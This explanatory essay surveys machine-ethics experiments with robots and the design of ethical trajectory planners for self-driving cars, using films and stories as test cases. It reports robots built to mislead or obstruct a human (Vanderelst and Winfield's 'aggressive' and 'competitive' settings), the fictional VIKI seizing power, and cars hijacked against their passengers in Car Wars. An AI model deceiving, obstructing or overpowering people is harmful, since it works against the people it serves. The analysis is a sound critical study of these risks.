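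*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) recreated the Bristol experiment on a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. At each step, each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole, and the robot could move to any square reachable in a straight line. The first human never fell in, while the second fell into the hole in about 72% of cases. The programmers had given the two humans equal priority, but the robot always moved first to the far corner, because that was the safe square nearest its goal, and this put the hole between it and the second human.

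Dennis and colleagues also used a model checker, a program that examines every possible run of another program, to prove that the robot's ethical software worked as they intended. The software would choose an action that it predicted would let a human fall only if it predicted that every other action would too. Despite this guarantee, the second human fell in most cases. The software looked only one action ahead, so it could not rule out a harmless move that would leave it with no good options later. As in the example of the car and the parked vans, the important choice came before anyone was in danger.

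### A separate ethical layer

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, moved the ethical software into a separate "ethical layer". The ordinary controller proposes several actions, and the ethical layer simulates each one, scores the results and selects the action for the controller to carry out. The layer can act as a last check before the robot moves, and engineers can inspect it without understanding the rest of the machine.

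They tested it on two NAO robots, which are humanoids about 60 centimetres tall. One again stood in for a human, and two tables marked places to which the robots could walk, one of them dangerous. The layer rated a robot's safety from its final distance *d* in metres from the dangerous place:

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

This gives about 0.08 at the place itself, 0.5 at 25 centimetres and 0.92 at half a metre. If an action left the human at 0.75 or below (within about 36 centimetres), the layer considered only the human's safety. Above that, it also considered orders and the robot's own safety.

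Four experiments tested the ranking of Asimov's laws. The robot avoided the dangerous place when nobody had told it to go there, but went when the human ordered it to. It also approached the danger to stop the human from reaching it, even if that meant putting off an order to go elsewhere.

Vanderelst and Winfield included a safeguard against needless switching. The layer imposed its best option only if that option scored at least 0.2 more than the next best. But every experiment had only one human, so they did not test the safeguard on the 2014 dilemma. It probably would not have been enough by itself, because if two rescues score the same, neither beats the other by 0.2, and the layer never makes the robot begin.

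Alvarez and colleagues found another weakness in a simulation based on the ethical layer. When a human was walking safely past the lava, their robot judged him to be in danger and tried to block his path. They could reduce these false alarms by having the robot step in later, but then it would more often be too late. They also point out that a robot could obey the First Law by never letting its owner leave the house.

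Robots in a small arena are useful for exposing timing faults. Clarke had predicted that a robot with two people to save might get stuck, but the wording of a rule cannot show whether the robot will freeze or run back and forth, or how often a little noise will get it unstuck. Researchers could observe this behavior in the e-pucks, which had real motors and delays.

The arena trials provide much less evidence about whether such a robot could protect people. The e-puck did not have to find the hole or recognise a human, because other equipment supplied both positions. The programmers had written the arena into the simulation, so the robot could not have responded to a new obstacle. H's reflex made every interception harmless, whereas a pedestrian might step round the robot, trip over it or jump into the road. The trials also did not test the numbers 4 and 10, because nothing was hurt in a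 collision or a fall.

### Helpful, competitive and aggressive robots

The same mechanism can also be used for other purposes. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) had two NAO robots play a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. Two marked places on the floor served as buttons, one right and one wrong. Only the second robot, which assisted the one standing in for a human, had information about which button was right. About once a second, the assistant predicted the results of doing nothing, walking to either button or pointing at either button.

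It then gave each outcome a value *q*. With *q*_h for how good the result was for the human and *q*_e for how good it was for the assistant, a single line of code determined the assistant's character:

- Helpful: *q* = *q*_h. If the human headed for the wrong button, the assistant pointed to the right one. Otherwise it did nothing.
- Competitive: *q* = *q*_e. The assistant walked to the right button itself, and blocked the human if she was going there too.
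- Aggressive: *q* = −*q*_h. If the human headed for the right button, the assistant pointed to the wrong one. If she was already making a mistake, it did not interfere.

The aggressive robot could mislead the human only because it could predict what would help her. In 2016 Vanderelst and Winfield still described ethical robots as a practical way to prevent harm, provided that legislation dealt with misuse. They were more pessimistic in the conference version of the same paper (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018), fearing that a manufacturer might build in subtle behaviour that exploited customers, that an owner might choose bad settings, or that an attacker might alter the ethical rules of a whole fleet of driverless cars. Encryption would not stop an attacker who had stolen the keys. They concluded that these risks raised serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into such vehicles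 at all.

They argue that explicit ethical rules make a robot uniquely vulnerable, because a few lines control so much of its behaviour. That concentration also lets engineers inspect and verify the ethical layer. The vulnerability is probably not unique, since an ordinary trajectory planner that scores paths by collision risk also contains a term whose sign an attacker could reverse.

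## Machines that rank lives in "I, Robot", "Voyager" and "STET"

Unlike the Bristol e-puck, which had no reason to prefer H to H2, the fictional machines in "I, Robot", "Voyager" and "STET" have a reason to save one life rather than another. In each story, somebody objects to that reason. Some of the machines' rules are specific enough to check with a little arithmetic.

### A detective, a girl and the odds

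In the film *I, Robot* (2004), which takes its title and three laws from Asimov, a lorry knocks two cars into a river. Del Spooner, a Chicago police detective, sinks in one car and a girl called Sarah in the other. A passing robot dives in but can rescue only one of them. It pulls out Spooner, and the girl drowns. *There is no 'I' in 'Robot'*, by the philosopher Christopher Grau (2010), gives the robot's estimates as a 45% chance of saving Spooner and 11% for the girl. IMDb's plot summary and the Charlotte Lozier Institute's review, *I, Robot (2004)*, give the same figures, and the review gives the girl's age as 12.

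The robot's rule is to save whoever has the better chance, and it counts every life the same. In a hundred accidents like this one, it would save about 45 people, whereas a robot that always went to the child would save about 11. To reverse the choice, a designer would have to count the child's life *w* times as much as the detective's, where

0.11 × *w* > 0.45

so *w* has to be more than about 4.1.

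Counting years of life would still favor Spooner. If he has 45 years left and the girl has 70, trying to save him gains about 20 expected years (0.45 × 45) and trying to save her gains about 8 (0.11 × 70). She would need 184 years left to match him. Under the same rule, the robot would choose her over a man with fewer than 17 years left, so her rescue would depend on who was in the other car.

| Rule | Score for Spooner | Score for the girl | Robot saves |
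|---|---|---|---|
| Better chance of survival | 0.45 | 0.11 | Spooner |
| More expected years of life | 20.3 | 7.7 | Spooner |
| A child counts three times as much | 0.45 | 0.33 | Spooner |
| A child counts five times as much | 0.45 | 0.55 | The girl |
| Children first, if their chance is at least 10% | No comparison | No comparison | The girl |

The percentages also have to measure how much the robot's help adds to each person's chances. In the film this makes no difference if both victims will certainly drown without help. But suppose Spooner had a 40% chance of freeing himself. The robot would then raise his chance by only 5 percentage points, while it could raise the girl's from 0 to 11%. Going to the girl would save 0.51 people on average (his 0.40 plus her 0.11), compared with 0.45 for going to Spooner, but a robot that compared only 45% with 11% would still choose Spooner.

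### What the detective objects to

Spooner says that the girl was "somebody's baby", that 11% was "more than enough" and that a human being would have known it. Grau isn't sure this makes sense, but he tries several interpretations.

Spooner might mean that the robot miscalculated. The girl had longer to live, was probably capable of great joy and may have had many people to mourn her, while Spooner is grumpy and has few friends. Grau compares this to poker, where a player may sensibly bet on a poor hand if the pot is large enough. On the figures above, the girl's longer life is worth a factor of about 1.6, so her joy and her mourners would have to supply another factor of 2.6 to justify saving her. A robot that worked like this would need to estimate how happy people were and how many friends they had, and it would tend to let lonely people drown. Grau calls this interpretation of Spooner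 a bit of a stretch.

Grau thinks Spooner more likely objects to the robot's calculating at all. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a man who can save either his wife or a stranger. If the man has to reason that morality permits husbands to save their wives in such situations, Williams said, he has "one thought too many". Grau finds support for his reading in a later scene, in which Spooner orders a robot to rescue a woman he is attached to instead of helping him stop VIKI, the central computer that is seizing power to protect humanity from itself.

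Williams's example doesn't fit the river scene well, though, because the girl was a stranger to the robot and it had no attachment that a calculation could interfere with. Grau also doubts that the objection applies to robots in general, because a designer can build a robot that has no wife, friends or projects of its own. He thinks this may even be a good reason to leave out such human traits.

Another objection concerns the people a machine affects. Utilitarianism is the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. Grau quotes John Rawls's criticism that it does not take the distinction between persons seriously, since it allows a gain to one person to make up for suffering inflicted on another. This objection is strong against VIKI, whose robots restrain and injure people for the good of the species, but weak against the robot in the river, which inflicted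 no suffering on the girl. In Foot's terms, the robot had a positive duty to help two people but could help only one.

Spooner's own phrase, "more than enough", suggests a simpler rule, that a rescuer should go to the child first as long as she has a real chance. A designer could apply this rule without measuring happiness, but would have to decide exactly what counts as a real chance. Spooner would set the threshold at 11% or lower, and he doesn't say what he would want at 2%. In every hundred such accidents, following the rule would save about 34 fewer people than rescuing whoever is more likely to survive. Many people might accept that loss.

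Spooner's complaint is probably strongest as an argument about consent. According to IMDb, he wanted the robot to save the girl instead of him. A human rescuer might have respected that, but under Asimov's laws a robot may not, because the First Law outranks any order. Thomson argued that someone who would not sacrifice himself should not sacrifice a stranger, and Spooner was ready to sacrifice himself. A designer could let people give up their own claim to rescue, but the robot would then have to judge whether a man in a sinking car means what he says. It would also have to require a minimum chance that the girl would survive, or it might abandon him for a child who was already dead.

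### Whether a robot could know the odds

The roboticist Robin Murphy, who co-wrote the alternative laws, took her students to a preview of the film. When the robot's choice came up, one of them hissed an obscene version of "how would the robot know that?" Murphy tells the story in *I, Robot (2004)* (2018), a review on her website, Robotics Through Science Fiction, and makes the same objection to debates about driverless cars. The robot in the film supposedly bases its odds on the victims' age, condition and injuries. A car's sensors, she says, mostly detect the road and the biggest gap. They can't detect who is sitting in another vehicle, and a network that supplied this information would violate privacy laws. She adds that recognising people and reasoning about them takes longer than an emergency allows, and that robots avoid obstacles by reflex, much as animals do.

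The last point is too strong for the trajectory planners described earlier, which work with objects the software has already classified as pedestrians or cyclists. But telling a pedestrian from a plastic bag is far easier than estimating how long a trapped child will survive under water, and no step in the loop from sensing to acting produces such an estimate.

Her objection casts doubt on the robot's precision more than on its choice. The robot didn't need the exact figures of 45% and 11%, only to know that one chance was much better than the other. Even if it had estimated Spooner's chance at twice its true value and the girl's at half, the true figures would be 22.5% and 22%, and Spooner's would still be slightly higher. A robot that knew only that one car was closer and less deep could reasonably go there first, as a human diver might.

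A robot needs more information to apply more elaborate rules. To count years of life, it must also estimate each victim's age and health, and to count mourners, it must have access to the victims' private lives. The question from Murphy's student would apply even more strongly to a robot that saved the girl on those grounds.

### Two patients with equal chances

In "Latent Image", an episode of the television series *Star Trek: Voyager* first broadcast on 20 January 1999, a machine must choose between two patients when neither has better odds of survival. The doctor on the starship *Voyager* is a computer program with a holographic body. Its makers intended it as a short-term stand-in for a human doctor, but it has run for years and developed a personality. Aliens attack the Doctor and two young officers, Harry Kim and Ahni Jetal. The Doctor is unharmed, but both officers are close to death.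 *Latent Image* (2021), a review of the episode, explains that only one treatment can save them, and it takes so long that whoever is treated second will die. The Doctor treats Kim, who is his friend, and Jetal dies during the operation.

After Jetal's funeral, the Doctor breaks down. *Evil Doctor, Ethical Android* (Grech, Scerri and Zammit, 2017) quotes the captain, Kathryn Janeway, who says that he developed a "feedback loop" between his ethical and cognitive subroutines and had the same thoughts over and over. She has his memories of Jetal's death deleted. Later he notices the gap, learns what happened and breaks down again. He tells the crew that two patients had equal chances of survival and that he chose the one he felt closer to, which he was not designed to do.

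The Doctor could save only one of the two officers, so his choice made no difference to the number of survivors. He acted at once and finished what he began, so he did better for his patients than the Bristol robot did in the 14 runs in which it saved neither H nor H2. But he can't justify choosing by friendship. A coin toss would have given Jetal a 50% chance of being treated. Choosing by friendship gave her no chance, and it would give none to any other patient who needed the same treatment at the same time as his friend.

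In *The Robots of Dawn*, a robot can satisfy the rule for ties by choosing at random and not reconsidering. The Doctor's program has neither instruction. Asimov's robots need the instruction not to reconsider so that they don't freeze before choosing, while the Doctor could have used it after he had chosen.

Grech and colleagues mention another possible reason for choosing Kim. He is the ship's operations officer and belongs to the bridge crew, while Jetal is a junior officer. On a damaged ship far from home, a commander might order the doctor to treat the more essential person first. That rule would be harsh but impartial, and the Doctor would have saved Kim under it too. Someone who watched only the operation could not tell which reason the Doctor had acted on, just as Calvin could not tell her sixty-three robots apart while they all behaved alike.

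The Doctor, at least, can easily see his own favouritism because the two patients' odds are exactly equal. In a real sickbay, he would have only estimates of those odds, each perhaps wrong by several percentage points. A small preference for a friend could then affect how he judged the evidence, and he would record that Kim had the better chance.

Janeway's repair deletes the memory but leaves the program unchanged. If the same thing happened again, the Doctor would still have no rule for breaking the tie between two patients, one of them his friend. The repair also destroys the kind of record that Murphy and Woods wanted every robot to keep for investigators. Janeway eventually doubts that she had the right to do it and lets him keep his memories. In TrekCore's synopsis, the crew sit with him and hope he will learn to accept what he did, but nobody suggests what he should do next time.

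During this vigil, in a speech printed in TrekCore's *Episode Quotes*, the Doctor claims that the events of the universe were determined twenty billion years ago. If so, he could not have chosen Jetal, and perhaps he has nothing to justify. But whoever writes the next version of his program must still decide how it should choose between patients. That person might follow Grau's advice and build a doctor without friendships, which would treat Kim and Jetal as equals and suffer no crisis.

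### A woodpecker and a child

Sarah Gailey's *STET*, a very short story published in Fireside Fiction in 2018, consists of a paragraph from an imaginary textbook about self-driving cars, its sixteen footnotes, and the comments exchanged by the textbook's editor and its author, Anna. "Stet" is a proofreader's instruction to leave the text as it stands, and Anna writes it after almost every cut the editor suggests. Her three-year-old daughter, Ursula, was looking up at the sky when she fell into the street in front of a self-driving car. The car could spare either the girl or a Carter's Woodpecker, an endangered bird, and it spared the bird.

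Anna spends nine and a half months learning to read the "weighted decision matrix" that the manufacturer used to start the car's training. The matrix compares one person with five, an old person with a young one, and a white person with a brown one. It doesn't compare a child with a woodpecker, or a human with any other animal, and no programmer decided that the bird was worth more.

According to the textbook paragraph, the most important source of the car's values was a general picture of what people care about, which the manufacturer assembled from social media, the way people typed and how their pupils responded to images. Scientific and legal databases, including lists of endangered species, came second, and programmers' instructions came third. During training, the software formed unforeseeable connections between all these data.

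Gailey leaves the reader to work out the mechanism from the footnotes. People spent a long time looking at pictures of Carter's Woodpecker, a rare bird that differs from other woodpeckers only by a white band on its tail, and the software treated this as a sign of value. Four wildlife protection acts also covered the bird. Anna points out that no act covered how self-driving cars weigh risks. When the car had to compare the bird with a little girl, its data included plenty of evidence that people wanted to protect the bird.

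The evidence was real, but it did not show which lives people value most. People pass laws to protect a rare woodpecker because each bird matters to the survival of its species and because nobody would otherwise protect it. They don't put three-year-old girls on a list of protected species, since everyone already agrees that a driver must not run them over. A value that everybody shares may therefore leave fewer traces in such data than one somebody had to campaign for. A survey would at least tell people that they were choosing whom a car should spare, whereas the manufacturer in the story measured where they looked.

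A gap in Asimov's laws tends to make a robot freeze or run in circles. In *STET*, training fills the gap in the decision matrix, and the car acts without any sign of trouble. That is arguably more dangerous, because people can see that a frozen robot's rules are incomplete. The manufacturer could have inspected every line of the car's matrix without finding anything about woodpeckers to correct.

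Anna says the company had time to act. A researcher, Foote, had already studied more than three million deaths and concluded that the software could not correctly judge the relative value of a human life. The programmers could have added a written directive to preserve human life. This short rule would cover the kingsnakes, brown bears and bald eagles that Anna also failed to find in the matrix. It would not help with a choice between two people, where a system trained on attention would presumably favour a celebrity over a stranger.

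Anna blames nearly everybody. She calls the death murder because "the car had a choice", tells her readers that they are responsible, and asks her editor how long she looked at the woodpecker and how long at Ursula's picture. In an interview with the magazine *Locus*, which Adelaide Fan Review's *STET* reprints, Gailey said the story was meant to explore "human accountability for failures of machine morality". The company is surely more accountable than the people who glanced at a picture of a bird, because it chose to use their glances as instructions for a car and they had no idea it was doing so.

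Anna is also a grieving mother, and Gailey gives the reader only her account. Anna assumes that the car recognised Ursula as a child and chose the bird over her. Nobody in the story checks the car's log. The software might have failed to detect a small girl on the ground, or detected her too late, and an investigator would have to rule out those ordinary failures before concluding that the car had the wrong values.

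### Who controls the code

The novelist Cory Doctorow thinks that discussions of whom a car should kill miss a more important question. Deakin University in Melbourne commissioned his story on the subject, *Car Wars*, which first appeared in 2016 and then in the journal *Limn* the following year (Doctorow, 2017). In the story, governments hold secret meetings to rank potential victims. Under their rankings, a car should save three children inside it over four in the street, but sacrifice three adults to save two children.

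These two entries imply a set of weights. The first means that a child in the car counts for more than 4/3 of a child in the street. If the three adults in the second entry are in the car and get the same bonus, the two children in the street must count for more than four adults in the street, so each child counts for more than two adults. The committee set this ratio whether or not any member worked it out. A robot using any ratio up to four would still have left the girl in *I, Robot* to drown.

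An owner who learns that these lists will sometimes make her car sacrifice her has a reason to change its software, so the manufacturer must lock her out of it. Doctorow argues in a Guardian column that this can't work, because anyone determined enough can break the lock on any device. People in Britain unlocked their mobile phones with downloaded software or at illegal businesses even before the telecoms regulator clarified in 2002 that unlocking was legal. Doctorow concludes that self-driving cars will never be safe if their safety depends on nobody altering them.

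He also thinks locks create new dangers. In *Car Wars*, police officials realise that a car which overrules its owner in an accident can do so at other times. Governments add secret instructions, some supplied by contractors as sealed code that the manufacturer's own engineers may not inspect. The Syrian government uses its access to turn cars on protesters in Damascus, with the terrified passengers still inside.

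The disaster in Melbourne begins when attackers with hidden faces step in front of cars and pretend to throw themselves under the wheels. The cars report suspicious behaviour, which brings the police, and each car receives an instruction to keep moving so that emergency vehicles can get through. The cars bunch together and block the road, which makes the instruction more urgent. Through trial and error, their software begins to drive faster, because that satisfies the instruction better. Eventually 45% of the city's vehicles are racing towards the outskirts in tight formation, and a burst tyre contributes to an enormous pile-up.

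Every special rule had a sensible purpose, and the attackers caused this just by finding situations in which the rules combined badly. They didn't have to steal a key or break a lock, so the story is better evidence against secret, untested rules than against locks as such. Doctorow does include a schoolgirl whose illegally modified car stays in the car park and takes her safely home on the day every other car in the valley drives off on its own. But he decided how well her software worked, and another teenager's modifications might have made a car more dangerous than the manufacturer's version.

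On his website, Craphound, Doctorow calls the trolley problem "trite and largely irrelevant". Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, agrees that it distracts people, but for a different reason. She argues that anyone who understands the mathematics autonomous vehicles use to learn will see that many other design choices matter far more morally.

Even if Doctorow is right about locks, someone still has to decide what the unlocked code should do. Digitopoly's *Who should control your car's software* (2015), a reply on an economics blog, accepts that the trolley problem is mostly irrelevant, but only because it expects every manufacturer to program cars to save the most lives. An owner who changes that rule can endanger other people, which is the usual reason for restricting individuals. Altered cars would also make traffic harder to predict, since other vehicles could not anticipate their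 reactions. Digitopoly concludes that if control over the software is impossible, self-driving cars may improve safety much less than their supporters hope.

In the television series *Upload* (2020), owners of self-driving cars choose whether the car prioritizes its occupants. A man riding in one asks his girlfriend, "You don't have 'prioritize occupant' on, do you?" Jalopnik's *That Amazon Series Upload May Have The Most Plausible Portrayal* infers that no law in the series dictates the setting and that some people disapprove of those who switch it on.

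Todd Karhu and Tomi Francis have studied what such a setting would do in collisions between cars. According to Stanford HAI's *HAI Weekly Seminar with Todd Karhu* (2019), they argue that most buyers will prefer a car that favours its occupants, so these cars will dominate the market unless the law prevents it, yet every passenger might be safer if nobody had one. To see how both can be true, suppose, with invented numbers, that the setting reduces the harm to a car's own passengers by 1 and increases the harm to the other car's passengers by 3.

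| Harm to your passengers | Other car's setting off | Other car's setting on |
|---|---|---|
| Your setting off | 5 | 8 |
| Your setting on | 4 | 7 |

Whatever the other owner does, you are better off by 1 with the setting on. The other owner reasons the same way, so if both have full control over the code, both cars end up at 7. Both owners would prefer 5, where the cars would have been if neither owner had touched the setting.

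Pedestrians have no car whose settings they can choose. A contributor to Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, points out that when a child is in the road there are at least two parties to consider, and that the child's parents would certainly put her life first. On this view, the owner is not entitled to choose alone. One reader of Schneier on Security's *Cory Doctorow on Software Security and the Internet of Things* (2015) would let owners alter their cars and, if an altered car killed someone, hold a trial to decide whether the alteration was the cause. But the court would need some idea of what the car should have done, and like the court in Kohler's case, it would act too late to help the victim.

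Doctorow's argument works best against a rule that kills owners in rare and spectacular accidents. In Prospect's *Driverless cars and a new kind of trolley problem*, the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan defends the trolley problem as an abstraction for trade-offs that occur all the time. A car's position in its lane and the way it overtakes can shift risk between its passengers and a cyclist. Even if the schoolgirl in *Car Wars* replaces all the manufacturer's software, the new software will still have to set how much room her car gives the cyclist.

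## The Munich planner that weighs risks to each road user

A car driving between a lorry and a cyclist can move half a metre away from the cyclist to reduce the danger to him, but this puts its own passengers at greater risk because it brings them closer to the much heavier lorry. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that calculates each road user's risk separately and considers how a path distributes the risk among them. The three researchers developed it at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) as a research system, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version of the paper in 2023. Geisslinger's dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), gives the example of the lorry and explains the planner in more detail.

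### From candidate paths to a risk for each person

The planner first generates a set of paths by varying the car's final sideways position and speed. Every path lasts 2 seconds. Geisslinger found that looking further ahead took more computing time without improving the driving much. Two seconds is just long enough for the car in the earlier braking example to stop from 50 km/h.

A neural network then predicts where the other road users will be, based on their movements over the last two seconds and a picture of the road layout. For every tenth of a second, it gives a most likely position surrounded by a bell-shaped spread of less likely ones. The probability of a collision at that moment is roughly the portion of the spread that lies inside the car's outline.

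The planner also estimates how badly each party would be hurt, starting from the sudden change in velocity that the crash would cause. For a road user A who collides with B, this is

Δ*v*_A = *m*_B / (*m*_A + *m*_B) × √(*v*_A² + *v*_B² − 2 *v*_A *v*_B cos α)

where *m* is mass, *v* is speed and α is the angle between their directions of travel. If a 1,500 kg car at 50 km/h hits a 75 kg pedestrian who is standing still, the pedestrian's velocity changes by about 47.6 km/h and the car's by about 2.4 km/h. The harm *H* to each of them then follows from

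*H* = 1 / (1 + e^(*c*₀ − *c*₁Δ*v* − *c*_area))

Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for people without protection, such as pedestrians and cyclists. The constant *c*_area depends on where the impact occurs. *H* is the probability of an injury of at least grade 3 ("serious") on a standard six-grade scale. Property damage doesn't count, and neither do age and sex, which ethics committees and the law in many countries do not allow a car to consider.

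The planner multiplies *H* by the collision probability *p* at each moment and takes the highest result as the person's risk for the whole path:

*R* = max(*p* × *H*)

Adding up the risks at each moment would count the same collision several times, since a pedestrian who is in the way after 1.2 seconds will probably still be in the way after 1.3.

### Five principles

The first principle is a cap on acceptable risk, *R*_max. The planner may not choose a path whose risk exceeds the cap as long as another path stays within it. For instance, a car would not overtake a cyclist on a narrow road if that exceeded the cap, because it could stay behind him. For the car's own passengers, the planner combines the risks of hitting different road users:

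*R* = 1 − (1 − *R*₁)(1 − *R*₂)…

Risks of 0.02 and 0.03 therefore make about 0.049.

In a harm dilemma, every path may exceed the cap. The planner then considers every physically possible path, preferring any that avoid the predicted positions of other road users. It scores these paths by risk alone, ignoring comfort and travel time, which it normally weighs against safety. The cap is therefore most useful earlier, when it can keep a car out of such a situation. But the planner only counts road users it has detected. A child hidden behind a parked van adds nothing to the calculated risk, so the cap does not make the car slow down.

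The other four principles are costs. With *n* road users, they are:

- Least total risk, which Geisslinger and colleagues call the Bayes principle: *J*_B = Σ*R*_i / *n*. This is the average risk.
- Equal treatment: *J*_E = Σ|*R*_i − *R*_j| / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2). This is the average gap between two people's risks, taken over all pairs.
- Protection of the worst-off, or maximin: *J*_M = (max *H*_i)^γ, with γ at least 1. This considers the worst possible injury and ignores how likely it is.
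- Responsibility: *J*_R = Σ*r*_i*R*_i, with *r*_i from 0 to just under 1. The planner subtracts this cost, so it gives less weight to the risk of people who caused the danger.

The planner adds them up with weights *w* and picks the path with the lowest total:

*J*_risk = *w*_B *J*_B + *w*_E *J*_E + *w*_M *J*_M − *w*_B *J*_R

Geisslinger uses three hypothetical choices, each between two options, to explain why he didn't rely on a single principle. In each, following one principle leads to an option that many people would reject.

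| Principle used alone | What it picks | What it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Least total risk | A 50% chance of harm 1.0 to one person and none to the other | A 50% chance of harm 0.6 to each |
| Equal treatment | Certain harm of 1.0 to both | A 10% chance of harm 0.1 to one and none to the other |
| Protection of the worst-off | Certain harm of 0.6 to one and 0.5 to the other | A 50% chance of harm 1.0 to each |

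To assign responsibility, the planner calculates the area each road user can physically and legally reach. If a cyclist runs a red light and a collision would happen outside his area, the planner assigns him responsibility and discounts his risk. Motor vehicles also get a small share of responsibility simply because they are heavy and fast. Geisslinger and colleagues hope that assigning responsibility will discourage people from stepping in front of cars they know will stop, as the attackers do in *Car Wars*. They admit that the software can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is running for his life.

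The 2022 formula has a flaw here, because *J*_B is an average but *J*_R is a sum. With two road users, each person's risk has a weight of 1/2 in the first term. If one of them has a responsibility of 0.6, the last term subtracts 0.6 from that weight, leaving −0.1. On these two terms alone, the planner would rank a path higher if it endangered him more. Vanderelst and Winfield used a minus sign to make a robot aggressive on purpose, but this effect would be accidental. Geisslinger's dissertation warns that the car could deliberately try to increase a responsible person's risk, and prevents this by dividing the responsibility term by the number of road users.

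The equality term can cause similar trouble. Suppose that a pedestrian's risk is 0.2 and the passenger's is 0. The average is 0.1 and the gap is 0.2, so with equal weights they add up to 0.3. On another path, the pedestrian's risk is still 0.2 but the passenger's is 0.1. The average is now 0.15 and the gap 0.1, which add up to 0.25, so the planner chooses this path, even though it endangers the passenger without making the pedestrian any safer. Philosophers call this levelling down. To rule it out, a designer has to give the average at least twice the weight of the gap.

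### A pedestrian and a cyclist

Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of the car while a cyclist is riding beside it. If the car brakes in a straight line, it has a 90% chance of hitting the pedestrian, at a low speed that would cause a harm of 0.25. If it swerves, it has a 30% chance of hitting the cyclist, with a harm of 0.6. The risk to the car's occupant is 0.01 for braking and 0.04 for swerving.

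Braking gives a total risk of 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.235, and swerving gives 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.22. The Bayes principle divides both totals by the number of road users, three, which doesn't change their order.

| Rule | Braking | Swerving | The car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least total risk (average) | 0.078 | 0.073 | Swerves |
| Equal treatment (average gap) | 0.150 | 0.120 | Swerves |
| Protection of the worst-off (greatest harm) | 0.25 | 0.60 | Brakes |
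| Least total risk, if the cyclist's probability is 0.35 | 0.078 | 0.083 | Brakes |
| Least total risk, if the pedestrian is half responsible | 0.041 | 0.073 | Brakes |

The last row uses the corrected formula. Even a responsibility of 7% would make the car brake instead of swerving, and so probably hit the pedestrian.

When the planner combines the first three rules with equal weights, the exponent γ in the maximin cost determines whom the car endangers, even if it is chosen only to keep the numbers in a convenient range. Risks are usually much smaller than harm estimates, because a risk is a harm multiplied by a usually small collision probability, and γ shrinks the maximin cost to a size similar to the risks. With γ = 1, braking has a cost of 0.48 and swerving 0.79, so the car brakes. With γ = 10, the maximin cost almost disappears, braking has a cost of 0.23 and swerving 0.20, and the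 car swerves at the cyclist. The switch comes at about γ = 6.6.

### How much the estimates matter

In this example, the option with the least total risk changes from swerving to braking once the cyclist's probability rises above 0.325, so an error of 2.5 percentage points reverses the decision. The decision also reverses if the pedestrian's true harm is below 0.233 instead of the estimated 0.25.

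The planner is unlikely to be that accurate. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, used the same prediction network and found that it often produced physically impossible movements and was overconfident, particularly about the first moments of each prediction. Whenever a prediction exceeded a limit on acceleration, they replaced it with a simpler one that kept the road user's speed and rate of turn constant. An overconfident prediction has too narrow a spread, which puts the collision probability too close to 0 or 1. Geisslinger and colleagues also left out errors in detecting and locating people, which come earlier in the loop.

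The harm estimates benefit from being based on real crashes, and they reasonably rise with the change in velocity. But the crash records were biased. A blow to the driver's side looked worse than the same blow to the other side because there is always somebody in the driver's seat, so Geisslinger and colleagues treated the two sides as equal. The planner can't tell who is in another vehicle, so it counts a full car as one road user, just like a car with only a driver.

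The harm scale also doesn't separate fatal injuries from other serious ones. A harm of 0.6 means a 60% chance of at least a serious injury, whether that injury would be a broken thigh or a fatal head wound. Geisslinger and colleagues chose this scale because they didn't want to decide whether death is always worse than a lifelong disability. As a result, the rule that protects the worst-off gives no more weight to an option that would probably kill someone than to one that would probably break their leg.

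A wrong choice between two nearly equal options adds little to the total. Here it would add only 0.015, about 7% of the lower figure. Designers can accept such mistakes if their only aim is to reduce injuries across a fleet. The error matters more to the pedestrian and the cyclist, because it determines which of them the car is likely to hit.

Near ties may also cause the dithering that Winfield saw in Bristol. The Munich planner starts from scratch at every step and gives no bonus to the path it is already following. In ordinary driving, the comfort cost penalises sudden changes of acceleration, which makes the car less likely to turn back, but the planner drops that cost when every path is too dangerous. The car's momentum probably offers some protection, because the original path is no longer available once the car has begun to swerve.

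### Who sets the weights

Geisslinger and colleagues did not fix the weights or the cap. They wanted society to agree on them, but they also thought it important that users have a choice, and suggested that countries, cultures or even individuals might want different settings. These aims conflict. If owners can choose, many will probably protect themselves at the expense of others, as in Karhu and Francis's argument about cars that favour their occupants.

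For his dissertation, Geisslinger designed a survey called the Ethical Vehicle Experiment to find the weights. He took the idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that people judge fairness more objectively if they don't know their own position. The participants therefore judge situations in which they aren't personally involved, and each answer limits which weights are possible. In the example above, with γ = 1, someone who wants the car to brake must accept that

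0.35 *w*_M > 0.005 *w*_B + 0.03 *w*_E

With enough answers of this kind, engineers can narrow the weights to a small range. A survey like this is more useful to them than a general statement that cars should be fair. But participants can only choose how to mix principles the engineers have already selected, and have no say in how the planner measures harm.

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, criticised the selection of principles. In Tolksdorf and colleagues' summary, they objected that the planner takes some principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other, as they do in the case of the pedestrian and the cyclist. Geisslinger answers that each principle corrects the others' mistakes, which is true of his three invented choices. However, a weighted sum doesn't explain why one principle should prevail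 in a particular case. The outcome depends on the weights, which still need a justification. Kirchmair and Paulo later wrote a book about such dilemmas. Hölzer's review of it, *Enter Technico* (2025), describes their conclusion that the people have to decide whom to save as a hard pill to swallow.

### The simulated trials

Geisslinger and colleagues ran the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenes from CommonRoad, a public collection for testing trajectory planners. Some scenes were recorded from real traffic in the United States, Europe and China, and others were invented and designed to be dangerous. The researchers weighted the principles equally but left out responsibility, because the simulated road users did not react to the car. The flaw in the responsibility formula therefore couldn't affect the results.

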